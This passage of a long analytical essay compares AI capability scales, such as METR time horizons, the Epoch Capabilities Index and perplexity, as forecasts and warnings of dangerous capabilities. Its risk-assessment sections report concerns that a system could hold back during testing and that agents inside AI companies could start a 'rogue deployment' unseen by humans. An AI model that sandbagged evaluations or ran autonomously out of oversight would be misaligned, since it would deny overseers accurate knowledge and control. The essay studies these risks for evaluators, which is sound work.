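| Converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the ECI, best system of any company on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last prediction is 26.7 hours, which puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9. Naam attributes this to benchmark designers needing tasks that can be mechanically graded pass or fail, so they select the neatest parts of a job. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

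A rough calculation from the two bands in OpenAI's data supports the size of the internal figure. If we treat the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a logistic curve through the October success rates, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The curve is very flat, so the 50% horizon is much longer, at about 2.2 hours.

The same calculation for March gives 13 minutes at 80% and 51 minutes at 50%. On these numbers, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months. Naam's claim of slow progress depends on the choice of 80%. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones, which matters to an employer but is not stagnation. The 80% figures also lie far outside the two bands, so a small error in either success rate would change them a lot.

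One objection from critics listed in Naam's addendum is that the ECI may not be the right index to convert. However, METR has now measured the best systems directly and found a 50% horizon of about a working week, so no conversion is needed. If their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier systems, they are between 7 and 10 hours instead of 26.7. That would reduce the largest multiple for OpenAI from 133 to between 33 and 50, which is still a very wide gap.

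Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This is a good reason to ignore the multiples of 133 and 177, which compare the best system from any company with what agents do inside OpenAI and Google. It does not affect the multiples of 33 and 41, because they compare the same models on both sides.

Anthropic's records cannot yet show whether its systems transfer better to real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's because "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and because the figure relies partly on ratings by Claude.

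METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, and attributes most of the speed-up to help from AI. Faster gains on well-defined tasks do not show how well a system does on messy ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help competitors. Naam calls the redaction irresponsible.

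The objection about impossible tasks weakens Naam's numbers more. METR checks that its benchmark tasks can be solved, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a program it cannot access, or to implement an idea that cannot work. No improvement in AI would make these tasks possible. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would only just reach an 80% success rate.

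The following table repeats the October calculation on the assumption that a fixed share of the tasks in both bands was impossible:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about 7-fold. At most 21% of the monitoring tasks can have been impossible, because agents succeeded at 79% of them. Nobody has published a comparable figure for other kinds of task.

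An hour may also represent different amounts of work in the two measurements. METR times contractors who have never seen the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates may describe researchers who know their own systems and get more done in an hour. A difference as large as the one between METR's contractors and maintainers (5 to 18 times) would by itself reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold, but the difference is probably smaller on the main suite. Ordinary errors in the human times matter less, since even the 2.3-fold systematic error in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would leave a gap of at least 14-fold.

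Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an AI system can take over at work. The exact multiples are much less certain, because they combine the effects of messiness, impossible tasks, human intervention and two ways of counting hours. A company that wants to predict its own results would do better to record success on its own tasks, by type as well as length. Success differed more between monitoring (79%) and serving code (25%) than between OpenAI's two bands of human time.

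### An untested scale

There is no comparable test of hierarchical complexity on new tasks, new kinds of task or real work. It might predict success well. Monitoring a training run mostly means applying known rules to new readings, while writing serving code means balancing speed, memory and accuracy, which is probably a higher-order task. But it is easy to assign orders that fit once the success rates are known, so a real test would require scorers to assign them before seeing the rates.

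The closest evidence on hierarchical complexity comes from two other frameworks that rank questions by the thinking they require. Bloom's taxonomy runs from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument, and Depth of Knowledge runs from recall to extended thinking. Kordi and colleagues compared both with IRT difficulty on ARC, a set of school science questions, and found only weak positive correlations. This result is a reason for caution about hierarchical complexity, but it doesn't test it, because school science covers a narrow range and neither framework uses Commons's rules.

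### A direct comparison

The existing studies use different tasks, systems and measures of success, so their results cannot show which scale predicts best. A study that could compare the scales would start with tasks that no AI system had attempted. Some would be new versions of familiar benchmark tasks, and some would be of kinds absent from existing benchmarks. Researchers would choose the rest at random from the work that employees in several organisations were about to do, whether or not they would have delegated it, so that changes in what people delegate would not bias the sample.

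Before any system ran, a team for each scale would submit a probability of success for every system on every task. Each team could use the same record of the systems' past results, plus its own information about the new tasks:

| Scale | Information about each new task |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical complexity | Its order, from trained scorers who work separately |
| Rated demands | Its levels on the 18 scales, from an AI rater |
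| IRT | Its difficulty, predicted from its description |
| Human time | Its length, from timing skilled people or from their estimates |

The IRT team could make a second set of forecasts after seeing how a few other systems did on each task. These forecasts would need to be scored separately, because the other teams would not have had that information.

Skilled people would also attempt the tasks, to help identify the impossible ones. Graders would judge each result without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced it, and automatic tests would score the same work where available. The organisers would then score the forecasts by squared error, separately for new tasks, new kinds of task and real work.

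The comparison would also need two other forecasts. One would predict the system's average past success rate for every task, and a scale that could not beat this forecast would be useless for prediction. The other would combine all four scales. If the combined forecast did no better than rated demands alone, evaluators could stop paying people to spend days on long tasks. If leaving human time out of the combined forecast made it clearly worse, the expense would be justified, at least for the kinds of work where the difference appeared.

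## Which scale warns of dangerous capabilities?

Companies keep records of the work they want AI to do, but evaluators also have to anticipate harmful tasks, such as an AI system breaking into computer networks unaided. To give developers and governments time to prepare, evaluators need to know where a dangerous task falls on the scale, how AI ability is changing over time, and what success rate on the task would count as dangerous.

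Suppose a skilled person would need 40 hours to steal a company's customer records over the internet. Suppose also that the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours, and that this horizon doubles every four months. An evaluator who treats 50% as the dangerous success rate would expect eight months to prepare, because 40 hours is two doublings away.

If a 10% success rate is enough to cause serious harm, there is no eight-month lead. On a logistic curve with the slope used earlier for an imaginary system, a system with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at 23% of 40-hour tasks. The best system would have reached 10% on those tasks nearly seven months ago, when the horizon was just over three hours. Changing the dangerous rate from 50% to 10% moves the warning about 15 months earlier, with the same data and trend.

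### How low a success rate is dangerous?

A thief who can try repeatedly does not need a reliable AI system. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). If each attempt has only a 1% chance, 20 attempts still give an 18% chance.

Repeated runs on the same task are strongly correlated, however, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, so retries usually help less than this. How much less depends on why the average is 10%. It also depends on whether the thief has to attack one particular company or can choose among many:

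| What lies behind a 10% average | 20 attempts on one company | One attempt on each of 20 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Every company has a 10% chance of being robbed per attempt | 88% | 88% |
| Half the companies are safe, and the rest have a 20% chance per attempt | 49% | 88% |
| One company in ten always gets robbed, and the rest are safe | 10% | 88% |

When repeated attempts at the same target are correlated, an attacker who fails once is likely to fail again. This helps protect that target, but it does little to protect the public if the attacker can switch to another. An evaluator who measures only repeated attempts at one task could therefore underestimate the danger.

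Other threats require a higher success rate. Retries help little if the first failure alerts the defenders, or if the attacker cannot tell a success from a failure. Automating AI research would also require more than occasional success, because each stage of a project builds on earlier ones and somebody has to find the mistakes. No single success rate suits all these threats, so a published 50% horizon is only a starting point for estimating when a particular threat will become serious.

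### Time horizons in risk assessments

METR's 2025 risk assessment of GPT-5 used the time horizon mainly as evidence of safety. A system with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes is unlikely to complete projects that take skilled people weeks, so it is also unlikely to automate AI research or survive for long outside its developer's control.

That argument fails if the measurement is misleading, for example because the system held back during the test. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR (2025) reports that the answers increased its confidence in the measured capabilities and the monitoring results. METR also expected the approach to need considerable work as systems improved.

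The safety margin shrank quickly. For example, suppose METR had treated a 40-hour horizon as the point of concern. GPT-5 was about four doublings short of it, which would have taken 29 months at the original seven-month doubling time. But METR measured horizons of about a working week in November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5's release. The newer measurement uses different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

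A horizon also measures only ability. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied the systems' capabilities and alignment and the companies' monitoring. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. A horizon could support only the claim about ability.

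Human time is hard to measure for dangerous tasks. Evaluators can time professionals on a hacking exercise, but they can't ask people to carry out a real attack or build a biological weapon. They have to time harmless substitutes or estimate the hours. An error in the resulting figure shifts the warning date, just as an error in the system's time horizon does. If the theft rated at 40 hours really takes a skilled person 20, the warning comes four months too late.

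### Detecting acceleration with an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can help detect a change in the speed of progress, although it has no dangerous tasks marked on its scale. Many evaluators would treat a sudden acceleration as a warning in itself, because it could mean AI has started to speed up its own development.

A speedup in progress can take months to detect. As a rough calculation, suppose the best score has been rising by 14 points a year and that rate suddenly doubles. The best score would then move above the old trend by a little over one point a month. Recent scores have a margin of error of about three points either way, so the gap would take between two and three months to equal a single system's margin of error. If progress sped up by only a quarter, it would take ten months. Scores also scatter around the trend, which makes real detection slower.

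Epoch AI has identified one acceleration in past data that appears on both scales. It estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% six months later, in October. Epoch AI links the acceleration to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, although OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated ECI speedup.

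The data behind this estimate include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, so the analysis came at least 19 months after the break. Someone looking for a break could probably have found it sooner. In a related analysis, Epoch AI tested how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon, it found strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards.

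METR used scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, to estimate that the company's systems have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then. The estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

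Adding systems from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

An index trend cannot show what caused an acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, but it based that figure on 11 weeks at the company, about 15 staff interviews, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

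### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic's reports show how hard it is to act on such a measurement. In August 2026, the company stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

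METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July systems was low, but METR considers it plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The interval around the AECI estimate extends well above and below 2, and the estimate depends on the spacing of the scale. A threshold for the speed of progress requires the scale to have equal steps, which Lewis and Lord give reasons to doubt. A threshold at a fixed level, such as "test every system that scores above 165", requires only that the scale put systems in the right order. An evaluator who wants a dependable trigger should therefore base it on level rather than speed, but can still investigate when the speed appears to change.

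The index is still better than some alternatives. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a staff survey about how the company's researchers used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that the report's argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated. A benchmark trend could reveal such an acceleration, which a test for full automation would miss.

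### What developers' thresholds say

Developers mostly describe dangerous capabilities in words. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, explains that developers use safety frameworks to name these capabilities in advance and to connect test results to decisions about development and release. A typical threshold describes how a system could help people cause a particular kind of harm.

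No developer appears to define a dangerous capability by a time horizon or an ECI score. The closest case is Anthropic's factor of two, which refers to the speed of progress. Indices still serve as supporting evidence. According to the online reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the index in the safety-policy evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview.

No developer's thresholds appear to use demand ratings or orders of hierarchical complexity either. This is understandable for complexity orders, because a scale with about three useful levels would often show no change before a model could do a dangerous task.

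The absence of demand ratings is more of a missed opportunity, because an evaluator could rate each step of an attack for the knowledge, reasoning and other abilities it requires without anyone carrying out the attack. If a system already had enough ability for every step except one that needed expert chemistry, its developer would know which ability to watch. But the published rubrics do not cover the ability to recover from mistakes over a long project, and nobody has shown that they predict success at dangerous work.

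### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their language models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Measuring perplexity does not require a set of tasks.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. At each point in a text it has not seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on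 capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

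Perplexity has an advantage as a warning because a developer could see a large improvement in it after pretraining, before the system learns to use tools and complete long tasks. It also does not require evaluators to find new tasks for each generation of systems.

But no dangerous task has a place on the perplexity scale. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity values. Perplexity would also have given almost no warning during a long period covered by OpenAI's data. As thezvi reads the chart, pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over about the same period, the ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

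Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Two Chinese articles, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, report Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

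| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model by 12 points.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make the loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to every word containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method or choice of data was evasive or legitimate.

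The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula with only perplexity and release date explained 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The 95% interval for the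 remaining speed is about a third to three quarters of the current speed.

Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer exactly, because companies under a limit would put more effort into whatever the limit still allowed. OpenAI's chart has been criticized for measuring perplexity on code when the company had trained recent models more heavily on code. The estimate answers this criticism because Ivanov got similar results with web text, code and a mixture of other data.

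Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer others. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit, and that progress would jump once it was lifted. Kaplan recommends tracking three things alongside loss, according to 凤凰网: a system's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators would again use an index such as the ECI to track the first of these.

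### How good are horizon forecasts?

A warning based on a trend is only as reliable as the forecast of that trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. Within weeks she called her forecast much too conservative, and it can now be compared with the result.

The table below compares her forecast with two simple extrapolations. Both start from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and run for 12 months. The slower one uses METR's original seven-month doubling time, and the faster one uses the 3.5-month doubling time that the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated from systems released in 2025.

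| Forecast or measurement for late 2026 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 17.5 hours |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| Cotra's 80th percentile | about 40 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 57 hours |
| METR's November 2026 update | about a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's median was too low by a factor of 1.7. That is about three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the current rate. A safety team that needs a year to prepare can tolerate an error of that size. A team that used the seven-month trend would have been more than four months behind.

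The measurements are too imprecise to judge these forecasts strictly. In February, METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already included Cotra's forecast for December. Understanding AI warned at the time that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, since Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate but roughly on it at 80%.

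One surprising result in one year isn't enough to establish which method is best, but it suggests that evaluators should plan for the faster of the plausible trends. A warning that comes too late usually does more harm than one that comes a few months early.

### Skills that a general scale misses

A system could also become dangerous in one field while its general ability barely changed. If a developer trained a system heavily on hacking, its hacking score might rise by 20 points. If hacking makes up a twentieth of the general index, that gain would raise the index by about one point, which is well within the margin of error. The general trend would look normal even though the system had become able to break into networks.

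Separate scales for each field reduce this problem, and Epoch AI already publishes a cybersecurity index. But each new scale needs its own tasks, and evaluators can build scales only for dangers they have thought of. A field-specific scale can also miss a sudden gain between tests, for example when a user gives an existing system a new tool.

Supporters of general scales can reply that the scales only need to show when to run more specific tests. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) first predicted a general score, based on people's preferences between chatbots, from a system's release date. It then used that score to predict results on particular benchmarks, including the hacking challenges in Cybench. It made separate forecasts for systems with basic and with highly optimised tools and instructions, because better software around the same language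 model can produce a dangerous result sooner.

The specific test can then measure the harm more directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes simulations in which novices attempt a central part of an attack, such as the steps towards a biological weapon, with and without an AI system. The difference in their success rates shows how much the system helps. Such tests are too expensive to run after every small update, so a general scale is useful for deciding when to repeat them.

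The reply is convincing for dangers that grow with general ability, if the trigger comes early enough. METR's horizon has roughly doubled with every four ECI points, so a developer could repeat the specific tests after each four-point rise, or about every three to four months at the recent rate. The developer would also need to repeat them whenever it trained a system on a dangerous subject or gave the system powerful new tools, regardless of its general score.

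## Which scale lasts as AI systems improve?

A developer that retests its systems after every four-point rise needs a scale that can still measure that rise as the systems improve. A scale can no longer do this when the best systems pass nearly every task, and statisticians can calculate how much precision it loses as systems approach that point.

### Test information

Test information measures how precisely a set of tasks locates a system's ability. In the Rasch model, a task that a system has a chance P of passing contributes P × (1 − P). The contribution is largest, at 0.25, when the system passes half the time. At 95% it is only 0.0475. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total, which gives the number of tasks needed for any chosen precision:

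| Chance of passing each task | Information per task | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 160 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | about 530 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,500 |

A task that a system fails 95% of the time also contributes 0.0475, so tasks far above a system's ability are as uninformative as tasks far below it. The two-parameter model multiplies the contribution by the square of the task's discrimination. A task with higher discrimination is therefore more informative about systems with ability near its difficulty, but it is informative over a narrower range of ability.

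A large suite can therefore contain little evidence about the best systems. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its attempts at the 82 METR tasks that take people up to four minutes. Those 82 tasks provide at most about as much evidence as six tasks with a 50% pass rate. The problem predates Opus 4.6. According to *how to game the metr plot*, the horizons of 2025's best systems fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks.

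### A 30-hour suite and a 16-hour limit

A scale based on human time has no upper limit in principle, but the longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours. One of the hardest was to fix the steering algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon to measure it accurately, so its measurements became unreliable well before horizons reached 30 hours.

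In January 2026, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. This brought the top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon down from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top was more than five times the central estimate. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the data that would take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and never solved the other five.

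The interval is lopsided because METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling the tasks. Most samples contain plenty of easy tasks that Opus 4.6 passes, so its horizon cannot be very short. But some samples contain few of the tasks the model fails, so the fitted curve barely falls within the suite's range and the point where it crosses 50% is an extrapolation. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

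Near the ceiling, the analyst's choices also matter more. METR tested several alternatives in March:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Replace the logistic curve with another reasonable one | Recent systems fall by up to 35% |
| Count every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | Recent systems fall by 10% to 15% |
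| Correct for random errors in human times | The best systems fall by perhaps 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

These effects overlap, so they can't be added together, and most of the results stay within METR's original intervals. But most of them lower the estimates, which suggests that the central estimates for the best systems of early 2026 were too high. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, and METR considers those results genuine.

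On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. That system is the last one on the chart that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed.

If the new horizon of about a working week is reliable, the TH2 tasks raised the limit in November from 16 hours to at least 40, a factor of 2.5. That is about 1.3 doublings, or less than five months of progress at the recent rate. The new limit may be well above 40 hours, because some TH2 tasks are far longer than anything in the old suite. Even so, at that rate each further doubling of the limit gives METR less than four more months. Kinniment and colleagues write in the full title of their update that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

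### What longer tasks cost

Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays the programmers it times at least $50 an hour. If METR wanted times from three successful attempts at each of 20 such tasks, and half of all attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in its 2025 paper, it would need about 120 attempts. That is 19,200 hours of work, which would cost at least $960,000, not including the cost of designing and checking the tasks. Recruitment would also be difficult, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

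The cost of timing a task grows in proportion to its length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an evaluator who wants the same number of timed tasks near the best system's horizon each year will pay about ten times as much as the year before.

Measuring how long tasks take humans requires a lot of labor as well as money. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR's staff say that collecting even the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years. They expect the work to grow exponentially with task length and the results to become less meaningful, partly because most jobs of 16 hours or more are not self-contained. They think the time horizon in its original form may at some point not be worth maintaining.

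Estimating how long tasks take humans is much cheaper than measuring it, and estimates have largely replaced measured times for the longest tasks. The January expansion added many long tasks, but the number of tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times fell from six to five.

A single estimate of a task's length is not much less accurate than a single timed attempt. METR found that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. But METR can average several attempts, while it usually has only one estimate.

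Random errors in time estimates also bias the top of the scale. Suppose ten tasks each really take ten hours, but the estimates range from three hours to 30. The task labelled "30 hours" will be among the longest in the suite, and an AI system that can do ten-hour tasks will often pass it, so the system's horizon will look longer than it is. For this reason, METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded times.

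### Work that no person has finished

Some tasks have no human completion time because no person has completed them. If mathematicians have worked on a conjecture for 10,000 hours in total without proving it, evaluators know only that a proof takes more work than that. If an AI system then proves it, the system has done something people have not, but evaluators still don't know how many hours the proof would have taken people. They could record the task as "more than 10,000 hours", as survival analysis does with an unfinished attempt. A suite of such tasks could show that a system's time horizon was very long, but could not give a figure for it.

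Large projects raise a different problem, because people can split them up. Cotra observes that several people could not usefully share the debugging of one failing test, since each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labour almost always has separate milestones and several workers. Many projects that take months may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. METR treats a thousand separate mathematics problems as many short tasks, not one long one. If it treated large projects the same way, very few tasks would count as a year long when measuring a time horizon.

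In the extreme case, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, and then the difference between a 200-hour and a 2,000-hour horizon would have little practical meaning.

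One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. A project one person could finish in a month might take a team a week, while a problem that can't be divided would take the team as long as one person. This would bring the scale closer to what makes long work hard, but it would be even more expensive to measure because the evaluator would have to pay the whole team.

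Human time is also becoming harder to define for ordinary work. In a progress report on its studies of developer productivity, METR (2026) notes that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure the time spent on each. Evaluators can ask contractors to work without AI, but the times may lengthen as people get out of practice at working that way.

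### Linking new benchmarks to old ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum score and does not depend on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI designed it because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Once a benchmark is saturated, it can stop affecting new systems' scores while harder benchmarks take its place.

The link between two benchmarks still needs systems that score between the floor and the ceiling on both. Epoch AI's published data on three mathematics benchmarks show how easily such systems can be missing. In those data, only five systems have scores on both GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems:

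| System | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% |

All five score near the floor on the harder benchmark, which shows that it is much harder but not how much harder with any precision. The next link, between OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, is better because eight entries in the same data score between 10% and 90% on both, although two of them score only 10% on FrontierMath.

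The index can connect GSM8K to the competition problems through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, but each link adds some error. If each of four links had an independent standard error of one ECI point, the standard error between the oldest and newest benchmarks would be two points. If every link were instead off by one point in the same direction, the total error would be four points.

Scores near the ceiling are weak links, even when they are available, because they change little with ECI. On WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, one ECI point changes the expected score by about two percentage points when a system scores around 50%, but by only 0.4 points at 95%. A two-point error in the score, perhaps from a few faulty tasks, would therefore shift the implied ECI by one point at 50% and by more than five at 95%.

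Evaluators could strengthen a link between benchmarks by running old systems on the new one, but only while those systems are available. When METR expanded its suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 systems. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the harness. Changing the harness can also disturb a link. On identical tasks, METR's estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new harness, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were well within the confidence intervals.

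The ECI also depends on other people continuing to build harder benchmarks. If they stopped, the best systems would soon have fewer than the four scores between 10% and 90% that Epoch AI requires.

### High levels with few tasks

Demand levels can in principle rise without limit, but the published rubrics put everything above level 4 into a single category, 5+. To measure a stronger system, evaluators would need to describe levels 6 and 7, find tasks at those levels, and check that an AI rater could recognise them. Recognising them may be hard for a rater that could not do the tasks itself.

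Until then, an ability estimate above level 5 depends on how steeply the evaluator assumes that success falls as difficulty rises. Suppose a system passes 90% of level 5 questions. Its estimated ability is 7.2 if the curve has a slope of 1 per level, and 9.4 if the slope is 0.5. Neither estimate is based on questions that the system found hard.

Hierarchical complexity reaches its limit sooner. Commons and colleagues named an order 15 without giving an example, and the examples at orders 13 and 14 are achievements such as founding a new field. Evaluators could not score these quickly in a benchmark, and experts might need years to decide whether an AI system's work amounted to a new field. The usable scale therefore ends around order 12, although the theory allows for orders above 15.

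### Do the remedies work?

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, and the January expansion shows that they can narrow an interval, but they can also become outdated before anyone uses them. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI systems rewrite existing programs. In April, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. METR wrote in its reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that MirrorCode seems to have been partly saturated while still in development, and that its tasks turned out to differ from those already in METR's suite.

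Spreading tasks over a wide range of difficulty makes a suite somewhat less precise now but lets it last longer. The following table compares two imaginary suites of 60 tasks under the Rasch model. One has every task at difficulty 0, and the other has ten tasks at each difficulty from 0 to 5.

| System's ability | Standard error, all tasks at 0 | Standard error, tasks from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
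| 3 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.52 |

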